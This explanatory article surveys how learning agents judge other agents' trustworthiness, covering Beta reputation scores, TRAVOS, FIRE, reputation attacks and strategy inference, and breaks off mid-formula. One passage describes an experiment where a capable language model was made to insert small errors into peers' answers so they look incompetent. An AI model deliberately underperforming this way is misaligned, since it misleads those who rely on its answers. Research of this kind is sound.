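# How learning agents model the trustworthiness of other agents from past interactions

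## What a model of another agent's trustworthiness is for

In computer science, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Many agents work among other agents, and some of their most important choices are about which ones to rely on. An agent usually cannot verify everything the others tell it or force them to keep agreements, so its best evidence is how they behaved before. Since the 1990s, researchers have built methods that use this evidence to model each peer, meaning any other agent whose answers or actions affect the agent making the choice. Early methods mostly counted good and bad encounters, while more recent ones use neural networks and language models that learn from experience.

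Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) set up one such choice in *Epistemic Context Learning*. They gave a language model a difficult exam question, the answers of four peers, and a record of how those peers had answered five earlier questions. It had to submit a single answer, and could adopt a peer's or keep its own. In one version, the peers were four different language models, one strong and three much smaller.

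In other situations the peer has something to gain from behaving badly. Suppose a buyer's software agent must decide whether to pay a seller before the goods arrive. The seller can cooperate by delivering what it promised, or defect by keeping the money and sending something worse. The buyer's record of their earlier dealings is useful evidence, but Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) point out in *Trust in multi-agent systems* that it can fail in an open market, where a seller can take the money for poor goods, leave, and return under a new identity with no history.

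Good rules remove some of the need to judge individuals. In an example from Ramchurn and colleagues, making the bids in an auction public prevents the auctioneer from tampering with them, whether or not the auctioneer is honest. But such rules can reduce efficiency, and they can't guarantee everything an agent cares about, such as whether a peer's answer to a physics question is correct. An agent uses a model of the peer to judge what the rules don't guarantee.

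### Trust, trustworthiness and two ways a peer can fail

A peer's trustworthiness is how likely it is to be correct, or to cooperate, when another agent relies on it. Trust is how far the relying agent acts as if the peer is trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* makes much the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. An agent can trust a peer too much, by relying on it when it is usually wrong, or too little, by ignoring it when it is usually right.

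Many philosophers think trust involves more than reliance. On their view, we can rely on an alarm clock but not trust it, because a broken clock disappoints us without betraying us. Others hold that trusting someone means judging the risk of relying on them to be low. Computational work mostly takes this second view. Critics object that it loses the difference between trust and reliance. That objection is fair for human friendship, but minor when an agent is deciding whose answer to submit.

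Computer scientists have also disagreed about how to define trust. Ramchurn and colleagues define it as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or reciprocate, even when it could gain more by defecting. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, argue that trust implies a decision, so a method that only produces scores is not yet a model of trust. They imagine one peer with a trust score of 0.6 and a reliability of 1 (the score is certain), and another with a score of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.4. An agent cannot choose between them from these numbers alone. Defining trust by what the agent does follows their view and allows an observer to measure it.

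A peer can fail because it lacks the ability to do better or because it chooses not to. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman describes a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London bank Hambros because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his repaired ship without payment. He needed £200,000 within half an hour. The manager arranged it in minutes, with nothing signed. To do so, he had to believe both that the shipowner was honest and that he could repay. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone made the same division in 1998, when they published the first computational model of trust to describe an agent's beliefs. As Pinyol and Sabater-Mir summarise it, the agent needs a competence belief (the peer is capable of the task) and a disposition belief (the peer will do it).

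The distinction matters most for prediction. A weak peer's errors depend on how hard the questions are, and they will probably continue at about the same rate. A peer that chooses its behaviour can be reliable for as long as that suits it, and its choices may depend on how the agent treats it. The past record does not always show whether errors come from weakness or choice. In a second version of their task, Zhou and colleagues built all four peers from one capable model and had it insert small errors into three peers' answers, which made those three look incompetent from their record.

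### From history to action

Most of the methods share a sequence of steps. Let H be the interaction history, the record of past rounds with a peer that the agent can observe. A function f condenses it into a peer profile B, an explicit summary that the agent uses in later decisions. From the profile the agent predicts the peer's next move a, and from the prediction it chooses its own action:

H → B = f(H) → Pr(a | B) → action

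Suppose a peer answered four of the last five questions correctly. An agent that simply counts would record "four right, one wrong", make the crude prediction that the next answer will be right with probability 0.8, and adopt that answer if 0.8 is high enough. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model broadly, as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may be about its next action, its goals, or the class of behaviour it belongs to.

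An agent can also skip the middle steps and map the history H straight to an action. Zhou and colleagues compared the two designs. In the direct one, the language model answers after reading the history, the new question and the peers' new answers together. In the other, it first writes a profile from the history alone, then answers from the profile, the question and the new answers, without seeing the history again.

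Albrecht and Stone call the two approaches implicit and explicit modelling, and see advantages in each. People can inspect an explicit model, and different planning methods can use the same one. An implicit model merges prediction and planning, which may let each process help the other. A profile can also leave out the order of events. A count of four out of five is the same whether the peer's one mistake came first or last. The order carries no information if the peer's accuracy is fixed, but it is the most important part of the record if the peer is getting worse. Albrecht and Stone list changing behaviour among the field's open problems, and note that many methods assume it doesn't happen. A direct policy has access to the whole record, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will use any of it.

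### When to rely on a peer and when to check

A prediction is worth having only if it can change what the agent does. Coleman treats the decision to trust as a bet. Let p be the probability that the peer proves good, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it does not. Declining to rely on the peer yields zero. The expected value of relying is

pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G, as Coleman puts it, or equivalently when

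p > L/(G + L).

Hambros stood to lose £200,000. Coleman gives no figure for the gain, which was mostly future business, but if the bank valued it at £10,000, the manager needed to be more than 95 per cent sure of being repaid. With a gain of G = 4 and a loss of L = 6, the threshold is 0.6.

An agent choosing among answers can use a peer's answer or its own. If every correct answer is worth the same, it should adopt the peer's answer when the peer is more likely to be right than it is. On forty hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen 3-4B, scored 55 per cent working alone after training, while Gemini 3 Flash, the strong peer in the first version of their task, scored 90 per cent. An agent that knew no science but always picked out that peer would also have scored about 90 per cent. Five past rounds give an agent some evidence of which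 peer that is. A peer that is right nine times in ten has a 59 per cent chance of a perfect record over five questions, compared with 3 per cent for a peer that is right half the time.

Often the agent can also check whether the peer is good this time before committing itself. Suppose checking always reduces its payoff by k. The agent then gains G when the peer is good and avoids losing L when it is not, so the expected value of checking is pG − k. With G = 4, L = 6 and k = 1, the choices compare as follows.

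| Probability that the peer is good | Rely without checking | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.0 | −0.2 | 0 | Decline |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | Check |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0 | Check |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0 | Rely |

The agent now has two thresholds instead of the single one at 0.6. It should check rather than decline when p is above k/G, which is 0.25, and rely without checking when p is above 1 − k/L, which is about 0.83. The check is worth most at the old threshold, where its value is GL/(G + L), or 2.4, so the agent should never check if k is higher than that. A manager who is already nearly certain has little reason to make another telephone call, which fits Coleman's remark that people seek information to move their estimate away from the point of indifference.

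The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, past some point, the more we monitor a person, the less we trust them, so how much an agent checks a peer can serve as an inverse measure of its trust. This measure works only if the stakes stay fixed. At p = 0.9, the agent in the table relies on its peer without checking. If the possible loss rises from 6 to 20, the agent should check, although its opinion of the peer has not changed.

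### Learning from reward

The calculation above assumes that someone has written down G, L and a formula for p. In reinforcement learning the agent has to find a good way of acting by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the mapping from what it has observed to the probabilities of its actions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the usual statement of the goal, which is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

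return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes γ as the value of time. For an agent with a partner, γ determines how much the partner's future goodwill is worth.

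A language model fits the same scheme. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy as the probability the model gives each possible token. A language-model agent is a language model whose text counts as a move, such as an answer it submits or a decision to cooperate. Training changes its network's weights, but even with fixed weights it can treat two peers differently, because their histories are part of the text it reads.

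Designers can train an agent with outcome reward, which is given for the final result of a task, such as a correct answer or a game's payoff. They can also add auxiliary reward to encourage a particular behaviour along the way. Zhou and colleagues used both. Their auxiliary reward gave the model one point for naming the reliable peer and none for naming any other. To give that reward, the designers must already know which peer is reliable. Outcome reward doesn't require this knowledge, but the agent has to discover for itself that the peers' records are worth reading. It may well find another route to a correct answer, for example by judging the arguments and ignoring who made them.

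### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

When the peer also pursues a reward, researchers usually study trust in a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) names the game's four payoffs temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and sucker (S), with T > R > P > S.

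The donation game is a simple version. A player who cooperates incurs a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates this with two men who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Giving blood harms the donor less than it helps the recipient. The table shows the payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1, with the agent's own payoff first.

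| | Peer cooperates | Peer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R, R = 2, 2 | S, T = −1, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | T, S = 3, −1 | P, P = 0, 0 |

If the peer cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the peer defects, it gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so even an accurate model of the peer is useless in a single round. In the trust game, by contrast, one player chooses how much money to send and the other chooses how much of the multiplied sum to return, so a forecast of the second player's behaviour matters even in one round.

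Repetition changes this, because a peer can respond in later rounds to what the agent does now. The best-known responsive strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It beat 13 other entries in a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in 1979, and won again in a field of 62 whose entrants knew the first result (Milinski, 2026, *Economic Games*). Against tit for tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 per round, for a return of 2/(1 − γ). An agent that always defects earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore has the higher return when γ is above 1/3, or in general above c/b.

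Now suppose that the peer cooperates whatever the agent does. The best response (the policy that earns the most against the peer's policy) is to defect in every round and collect 3 each time. An agent that cares only about its own payoff therefore has reason to exploit this peer and to cooperate with the one that would retaliate, even though this peer is, if anything, more trustworthy. To decide whether to cooperate, the agent needs to know what a peer's cooperation depends on as well as how likely it is.

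The record may not contain that information. As long as the agent cooperates, tit for tat, the unconditional cooperator and a peer playing the strategy known as grim, which cooperates until the first defection and never again, all leave a history of unbroken cooperation. The agent can tell them apart only by defecting at least once. Albrecht and Stone warn that an action which tests another agent may also change its behaviour in unintended ways. For example, at γ = 0.9, steady cooperation with a grim peer is worth 20 points, while an agent that defects in the first round to test that peer gets 3.

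## Trust scores computed from good and bad encounters (2002–2026)

The simplest peer profile is a count of good and bad encounters. eBay's early reputation system added up positive and negative ratings, so a seller could raise its total by selling more, even if it sometimes cheated. The proportion of good encounters avoids this problem but is misleading when the record is short, because a peer with one good encounter and no bad ones gets a perfect score. In the early 2000s, researchers adopted a better formula from statistics, and much of the later work addresses problems that formula didn't solve.

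### The Beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, treat a peer like a biased coin. Each encounter turns out well with some fixed probability p, which the agent does not know. Before the first encounter, the agent considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. If p were known, the chance of seeing r good and s bad encounters would be proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the agent's updated distribution over p is proportional to the same expression. Statisticians call this a Beta distribution, with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and its mean is

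expected reliability = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

In effect, the agent adds one imaginary good encounter and one imaginary bad one to the record, then calculates the proportion of good encounters. An unknown peer scores 0.5. A peer with 8 good encounters and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, slightly less than the raw proportion of 0.8.

A peer with no bad encounters scores 0.83 after 4 good ones and 0.98 after 40. The gap comes entirely from the amount of evidence. The distributions differ even more than the means. The chance that the peer's true reliability is below 0.8 is 33 per cent after 4 good encounters and about 1 in 10,000 after 40.

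Teacy (2006) shows in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* that the expected value of relying on a peer in a single decision depends only on the mean of the distribution. A peer with 49 good encounters and 9 bad ones also scores 0.83, so an agent that must choose now should treat it the same as the peer with 4 good and 0 bad. Certainty matters when the agent can learn more before deciding. One more bad encounter would lower the score of the peer with the short record to 0.71, but the other peer's only to 0.82. Asking other agents is therefore much more likely to change the agent's mind about the peer with the short record.

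Agents can pool their evidence by adding their counts, provided that they don't count the same encounter twice. Jøsang and Ismail also give more weight to reports from agents with good reputations. A report from an agent with no record has no effect, while one from an agent with 1,000 good encounters and no bad ones gets almost full weight. This scheme has a weakness, because an honest seller is not necessarily a good judge of other sellers. Jøsang's 2007 tutorial *Trust and Reputation Systems* distinguishes the two kinds of trust with the example of a friend who recommends a car mechanic. We may trust the friend's advice about mechanics without trusting the friend to repair the car.

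The tutorial also replaces the two counts with a separate count for each grade on a five-point scale. A peer with ten average ratings and an erratic peer with five of the lowest grade and five of the highest both get an overall score of 0.5, so an agent can tell them apart only by the separate counts.

### What forgetting costs

Peers can change, so Jøsang and Ismail let old encounters fade. Before recording a new result, the agent multiplies both of its existing counts by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1:

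r ← λr + new good
s ← λs + new bad

At λ = 1 all encounters count equally, and at λ = 0 only the latest one counts. Suppose a peer behaves well 25 times and then badly every time after that. At λ = 1 its score falls below one half only at the 26th bad encounter, while at λ = 0.9 it does so at the seventh.

Discounting old encounters also limits how much evidence the agent can hold. The two counts together can't exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is ten encounters at λ = 0.9, so even a peer that has never failed can't score above 11/12 (about 0.92). If the possible loss is 20 and a check costs 1, an agent should rely on a peer unchecked only when the probability of good behaviour is above 0.95. At λ = 0.9, it would therefore never stop checking, even if the peer never failed. Increasing λ to 0.99 raises the maximum score to about 0.99, but the peer that turned bad after 25 good encounters would then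 keep a score above one half until its 20th bad one.

### TRAVOS: judging witnesses by their past reports

A witness is an agent that reports its own encounters with a peer. In *TRAVOS*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) proposed a method by which an agent relies on witnesses only when necessary and trusts each one according to how accurate its earlier reports were.

The agent starts from its own encounters, and its trust in the peer is the Beta mean. Its confidence in that value is the share of the Beta distribution that lies within a chosen margin of the mean. With a margin of 0.1, its confidence is about 0.50 for a peer with 4 good encounters and no bad ones, and more than 0.99 for a peer with 40 good and no bad. If the agent requires a confidence of 0.95, it will ask witnesses about the first peer but not the second. Teacy and colleagues include this test because reports can mislead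 and take effort to collect, which may outweigh a small gain in accuracy when the agent has a long record of its own.

Adding the witnesses' counts to the agent's own would be correct if witnesses told the truth and the peer treated everyone alike. Often neither is true. In Teacy's example, a video service reaches two customers over networks of different quality, so one customer's honest report misleads the other. Liars can do more damage, because they can invent any number of encounters. Teacy and colleagues start with a record of about 800 encounters and a mean of 0.66. A report of 400 encounters, half of them good, pulls the mean down to 0.61. A report of 10,000, also half good, leaves the original record with little influence and pulls the mean down to 0.51.

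TRAVOS therefore shrinks each report before adding it. Suppose a witness reports 40 good encounters and no bad ones, for a mean of 0.98. The agent looks up the earlier occasions when this witness gave a report in the same fifth of the scale, between 0.8 and 1, and counts how its own later encounters with those peers went. If nine out of ten went well, the outcomes form a new Beta distribution, with 68 per cent of its mass between 0.8 and 1. Teacy and colleagues take this share, ρ, as the probability that the report is accurate. The agent then moves the report towards an empty record, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289:

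adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ(reported mean − 0.5)
adjusted standard deviation = 0.289 + ρ(reported standard deviation − 0.289)

Converting these two numbers back into counts gives about 8.3 good encounters and 1.0 bad one. The same favorable report from a witness with no history has ρ = 0.2, the width of the interval, and shrinks to about one good encounter and a third of a bad one. If eight of the ten encounters that followed the witness's earlier praise had been bad, both counts would shrink almost to zero.

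Teacy and colleagues tested the method in a simulated market with 20 witnesses and 101 providers, whose reliabilities ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The buyer had never dealt with any of the providers, so it had to estimate their reliability from the witnesses' reports alone. They compared the method with an extended version of the Beta system that ignores reports far from the average, and so assumes that most witnesses are accurate. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

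In some runs, ten or all twenty of the witnesses lied by inverting their reports, so that a reliability of 0.9 became 0.1. In these runs, TRAVOS's average error was never larger than the Beta system's, and it fell as the buyer gained experience with the witnesses, while the Beta system's stayed the same. A buyer that guesses 0.5 for every provider is wrong by 0.25 on average. Both methods did better than this with ten liars but worse with twenty. The Beta system had a small advantage when all the witnesses were honest but imprecise and the buyer had fewer than ten past encounters with each. These witnesses' errors averaged out to zero, so judging each witness separately had little benefit.

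Witness reports can also make a well-informed agent's estimates less accurate. In another test with ten liars, the buyer had some experience of the providers and ten past encounters with each witness. For a while, it made larger errors when it combined the reports with its own experience than when it ignored them. The problem disappeared when the buyer had twenty past encounters with each witness. TRAVOS also assumes that a peer's behaviour never changes, an assumption that Teacy and colleagues acknowledge is often unsafe.

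An agent that has just joined a market may have no encounters of its own and know no witnesses. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, a model that combines four sources of information about a peer: the agent's own encounters with it, reports from witnesses, the relationship between the two agents (for example, the same company owns both), and certified references that the peer collects from earlier partners and presents itself. The references were the new source, and a newcomer can use them at once, without searching for witnesses. However, the peer has every reason to show only its best references, so they are better evidence of what it can do than of what it usually does.

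### Scores inside learning systems

TRAVOS and FIRE estimate how reliable a peer is and leave the decision to a separate rule. More recent systems have built similar scores into the training of reinforcement learners, and designers now also give credibility scores to the members of language-model teams. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, describe a set of twenty simulated environments for learners that must cooperate and compete with the same partners. In some of them, each agent i holds a trust score T between 0 and 1 for each partner j. After every round, a signal s compares what the partner contributed with a baseline. The signal approaches 1 when the partner contributes much more than the baseline and −1 when it contributes much less. The update is

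T ← T + 0.10 · max(0, s) · (1 − T) − 0.30 · max(0, −s) · T.

A fully good round closes a tenth of the gap between the current score and 1, and a fully bad round removes three tenths of the score. Pant and Yu chose these rates to reflect research on human relationships, which suggests that it takes about three good acts to make up for one bad one. But the number of good rounds needed under their rule depends on the score before the bad round. If the score starts at T, a fully bad round lowers it to 0.7T, and n fully good rounds then raise it to 1 − 0.9ⁿ(1 − 0.7T). The table gives the smallest n that restores the original score, next to the number of good encounters the Beta system needs without forgetting, which is T/(1 − T) rounded up.

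| Trust before the bad round | Trust after it | Good rounds to recover, Coopetition-Gym | Good encounters to recover, Beta system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 33 | 99 |

The three-to-one ratio holds only for scores near 0.5. The Beta system also makes a bad encounter harder to repair when the score is high, although it has no deliberate bias against bad behaviour. The asymmetric rule is stricter than the Beta system over most of the scale but more lenient at the very top. Because the asymmetric rule stores only the current score, a single bad round lowers the score of a peer with 1,000 good rounds as much as that of a peer that reached the same score in 20.

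*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), the technical report behind these environments, gives a fuller version of the rule. A bad round lowers trust by up to 50 per cent more when the agent depends heavily on the partner. Bad rounds also add to a separate damage score, R, which fades by 3 per cent a round. Good rounds raise trust at only 1 − R times the usual rate. With the report's typical values, one fully bad round sets R to 0.6. Trust then takes six good rounds instead of three to return from 0.35 to 0.5, even if the agent doesn't depend on the partner at all. In the formula, 1 − R only slows recovery, although the report calls it a ceiling on trust. Because the damage fades, a partner that behaves well for long enough can regain almost full trust.

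In this framework the score also affects the agents' rewards. An agent that matches a partner's generous contribution gets a bonus proportional to its trust in that partner. A learner can therefore discover that bad behaviour lowers its rewards, but only because the designers have already decided what counts as bad and how much it reduces trust.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, applied a simpler score to automated cars merging onto a motorway. Each car updates its trust in a neighbouring vehicle by

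T ← 0.4T + 0.6δ,

where δ is 1 if the neighbour's last action helped the car reach its goal and 0 if it did not. Trust starts at 0.5. When it is at least 0.4, the car plans its manoeuvre as a cooperative game, and otherwise it plans for itself. Higher trust also gives the neighbours' rewards more weight in the car's own reward during training.

With these settings, the car discounts past actions so quickly that its choice of game depends only on the neighbour's last action. A helpful action always brings trust to at least 0.6, and an unhelpful one always brings it below 0.4. The choice of game is therefore a form of tit for tat, and earlier actions affect only the weight in the reward.

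In simulations with 900 vehicles an hour, all automated, 2.5 per cent of merges led to a collision, compared with 5.2 per cent under fixed rules and 4 per cent for cars that learned without cooperating. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the trust score. Pan and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed, and report a collision figure of 1.2 per cent for the full system and 1.5 per cent without the trust score. They label these figures as reductions but discuss them as collision rates, and the full system did better only if they are rates.

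### Attacks on trust scores and how designers respond

A peer that knows how others calculate its score can behave well only when doing so raises the score. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by praising each other and making some honest sales. The fraud combined at least two of the seven kinds of attack that *Rational Trust Modeling* (Nojoumian, 2017) lists: fake praise among partners, and good conduct until the score is high enough to be worth abusing.

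False witnesses may praise a partner or attack a competitor. The extended Beta system discards unusual reports, which fails when most witnesses are lying. This can easily happen with a new seller, because its friends may be the only agents reporting on it. TRAVOS can deal with a lying majority, but only after the agent has been misled often enough to recognise the liars. Huynh and colleagues describe another approach, by Jurca and Faltings, in which agents buy and sell reports through brokers, with payments set so that those who report falsely gradually lose money. This works for reports of whether a peer cooperated or cheated, but may not work for finer ratings.

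New identities are harder to deal with, and Jøsang and Ismail assumed that no agent could change its identity. Without that assumption, cheats can gain by leaving and returning under a new name. Under their formula, a seller with one good encounter and four bad ones scores 0.29, but it would restart at 0.5. Jøsang's tutorial suggests giving newcomers the average score of the whole community, which is a sensible forecast if most newcomers are honest. But in a market where the average is 0.9, any seller below 0.9 would gain by starting again. In SPORAS, an earlier system that Huynh and colleagues review, newcomers start at the lowest possible score and nobody can fall below it, so a new name never helps. Honest newcomers also have to start at the lowest score, and some may decide not to join.

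A seller can also behave well in small deals and then cheat in a large one. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting feedback by the value of the deal. If a $100 sale counts as one encounter, twenty honest $5 sales add up to one good encounter and give a score of 0.67, instead of 0.95 if each sale counted as a full encounter. A seller can still build its score on medium-sized deals and cheat on a very large one. In SPORAS, such a betrayal does less damage to the seller's score, because each rating changes high scores less. Under the asymmetric rule in Coopetition-Gym, a peer with more trust loses more trust after a betrayal, but this deters only a peer that plans to stay.

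Nojoumian proposes choosing the rule for updating trust scores so that a selfish seller has no reason to cheat. In the example, a seller's score T runs from −1 to 1, and the seller earns Ω(T + 1)/2 per round, where Ω might be $100. An honest sale raises the score by μ and a dishonest one lowers it by μ, so cheating costs the seller Ωμ in that round's earnings. Selling a faulty item saves slightly more, Ω(μ + σ), so the seller gains Ωσ by cheating.

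Nojoumian then adds a bonus v to the score, which grows with the seller's time in the market. A seller that cheats and comes back under a new name loses the bonus. If it wins the bonus back in five equal steps, its total loss is

Ω · (v/2) · (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 1.5Ωv.

Cheating and leaving is unprofitable for the seller when 1.5v is greater than σ, its extra gain from cheating. With a bonus of 0.1 and Ω = $100, the seller stays honest if σ is less than $15.

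This result is limited because the bonus goes to honest and dishonest sellers alike, so a seller that cheats once and keeps its name also keeps the bonus and still gains Ωσ in that round. It might later lose enough sales through its lower score to cancel that gain, but the calculation leaves out later sales. A new seller has no bonus to lose, and an old one may have the chance to commit a single fraud worth more than its bonus. Nojoumian presents this as an example and suggests other terms for other attacks, such as a heavier penalty for cheating in expensive deals. For attacks by groups, Nojoumian suggests only that more complicated terms could help.

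Companies have used reputation systems for years without solving these problems. Jøsang cites a study of eBay by Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, which found that 60.7 per cent of buyers and 51.7 per cent of sellers rated each other, although a rating mostly benefits other people. Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest that a weak system may still encourage good behaviour if its users believe that it works, or if it responds quickly to bad behaviour and makes it hard for newcomers to get established. Belief is less likely to work when the users are learning agents, because they can find out by trial and error which bad behaviour goes unpunished.

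## Models of a peer's strategy, from fictitious play to neural networks (1951–2021)

A trust score measures how often a peer has behaved well, but not what its behaviour depends on. Suppose an agent in the donation game alternates between defecting and cooperating for ten rounds. Tit for tat, which copies the agent's previous move, cooperates in five of them. A peer that chooses each move by flipping a coin also cooperates in about five. The Beta system gives either peer a score of 0.5 after five good rounds and five bad ones.

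The two peers call for opposite replies. With the same payoffs as before (b = 3 and c = 1), the agent averages 1.5 a round against the coin-flipper if it always defects, and only 0.5 if it always cooperates. Against tit for tat, a patient agent does better by cooperating. The agent can tell the two apart from the interaction history, because tit for tat cooperated after every cooperation and defected after every defection, but the score leaves out this pattern. To use it, the agent needs a model of the peer's strategy, which gives the probability of each move after any history.

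### Fictitious play

Researchers began with something simpler. The mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 and published it in 1951, as a way to calculate the value of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player assumes that the other picks its moves at random with fixed probabilities. It estimates these from the frequencies of the other's past moves, then plays the best response to them. Let y(t) be the estimated probability of cooperation after t rounds, and let m be 1 if the peer cooperates in the next round and 0 if it defects. Then

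y(t + 1) = (t · y(t) + m)/(t + 1).

This is the raw proportion of good encounters, without the Beta system's two imaginary ones.

*An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved that in zero-sum games, the problem Brown had in mind, the players' estimates converge to a solution. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley used a game with three possible moves for each player to show that in other games the estimates may never settle. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2005) points out that the order of play can also matter. Brown had the players take turns, while most later researchers let them update at the same time. Suppose two people want to meet, and one goes to the station while the other goes to the café. If both respond at once to what they saw, they swap places and miss each other again, but if they take turns, the second person responds to the first one's latest move and they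 meet.

In the donation game, defecting is the best response to any fixed probability that the peer cooperates, so a player using fictitious play always defects. Against tit for tat, its estimate of the peer's cooperation falls towards zero and its forecasts become more accurate. But it tracks only how often the peer cooperates, so it can't detect that its own defections caused the peer's.

Albrecht and Stone describe many methods that keep separate frequencies of a peer's moves for different situations. An agent that counts the peer's moves after its own cooperations separately from those after its own defections can tell tit for tat from a coin-flipper within a few rounds. But the number of situations grows quickly with the number of past rounds considered. A round between two players with two moves each has four possible outcomes, so an agent that considers the last three rounds needs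 64 sets of frequencies, and one that considers the last five needs 1,024. Most of these sets would be empty in a short record.

### Inferring a peer's type

An agent can learn faster if it starts with a list of complete strategies, called types, and works out which one best fits the peer. Game theorists have studied this approach since the 1960s. Each type assigns a probability to every move after every history. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief in a type after history H is proportional to its prior belief multiplied by the probability that this type would have produced H:

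Pr(type | H) ∝ Pr(type) · Pr(H | type).

Suppose the agent considers three types of peer. A steady cooperator, with a prior of 0.6, cooperates 90 per cent of the time. A coin-flipper, with a prior of 0.3, cooperates half the time. An imitator, with a prior of 0.1, cooperates every time until it betrays the agent late in the game. If the peer cooperates in each of the first five rounds, multiplying each type's prior by the probability that it would do so gives 0.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.354 for the steady cooperator, 0.3 × 0.5⁵ = 0.009 for the coin-flipper and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the imitator. Dividing each product by their sum gives beliefs of about 0.76, 0.02 and 0.22.

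After five rounds of cooperation, the agent's belief that the peer is an imitator has more than doubled, because an imitator is certain to produce this record while a steady cooperator will often defect at least once in five rounds. The table continues the calculation for longer records. The second-to-last column gives the probability that the peer cooperates in the next round if that round is too early for an imitator to betray the agent. The last column gives the same probability if an imitator would betray the agent in that round.

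| Cooperations in a row | Steady cooperator | Coin-flipper | Imitator | Cooperates next, ordinary round | Cooperates next, betrayal round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.68 | < 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.42 | < 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.08 | < 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

After 40 cooperations, the Beta system's score of 0.98 is a good forecast for an ordinary round but a very poor one for the most important round. The result depends on the priors, though less than one might expect. With a prior of 0.1, the imitator becomes more likely than the steady cooperator at the 18th cooperation, and lowering that prior to 0.001 would delay this only to the 61st.

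An early defection can even be a reason to trust a peer more. A peer that cooperated in four of the first five rounds can't be the imitator, and is a steady cooperator with probability 0.81. The agent should expect it to cooperate in the betrayal round with probability 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the peer that cooperated all five times.

### Why a selfish player imitates a trustworthy one

Economists had already explained why such an imitator might exist. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a puzzle about a chain store that faces a new rival in one town after another. If a rival opens a shop, the chain can tolerate it or start a price war that hurts both. In the last town, the chain has no future rivals to deter, so it won't fight and the rival enters. The chain then has no reason to fight in the second-to-last town either, and the same argument works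 all the way back to the first, even though fighting the first few rivals might seem a good way to deter the rest.

Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption, so that the rivals now think there is a small probability that the chain is "strong", meaning that it profits from a price war. An ordinary chain can exploit this doubt by behaving like a strong one. Suppose that a rival gains x by entering unopposed and loses 1 − x in a price war. With n towns left, it stays out if it thinks the probability that the chain is strong is above xⁿ. For x = 1/2 and ten towns left, this threshold is 1/1,024, so a rival that puts the probability at 1/1,000 stays out.

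An ordinary chain stops reliably imitating a strong one near the end. If rivals initially put the probability that the chain is strong at 1/10, the rival in the third-to-last town enters, because the probability needed to deter entry has risen to 1/8 there. An ordinary chain fights this rival only some of the time. If the chain fights, the rivals' belief that it is strong rises to 1/4, because a strong chain always fights. If it gives in even once, every later rival knows it is ordinary.

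The chain store wants a reputation for toughness, but the argument also works for cooperation. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, considered a selfish player whose partner thinks there is a probability δ that it can only play tit for tat. On a scale where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0, they proved that the selfish player follows tit for tat exactly for as long as more than

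(2T − 4S + 2δ)/δ

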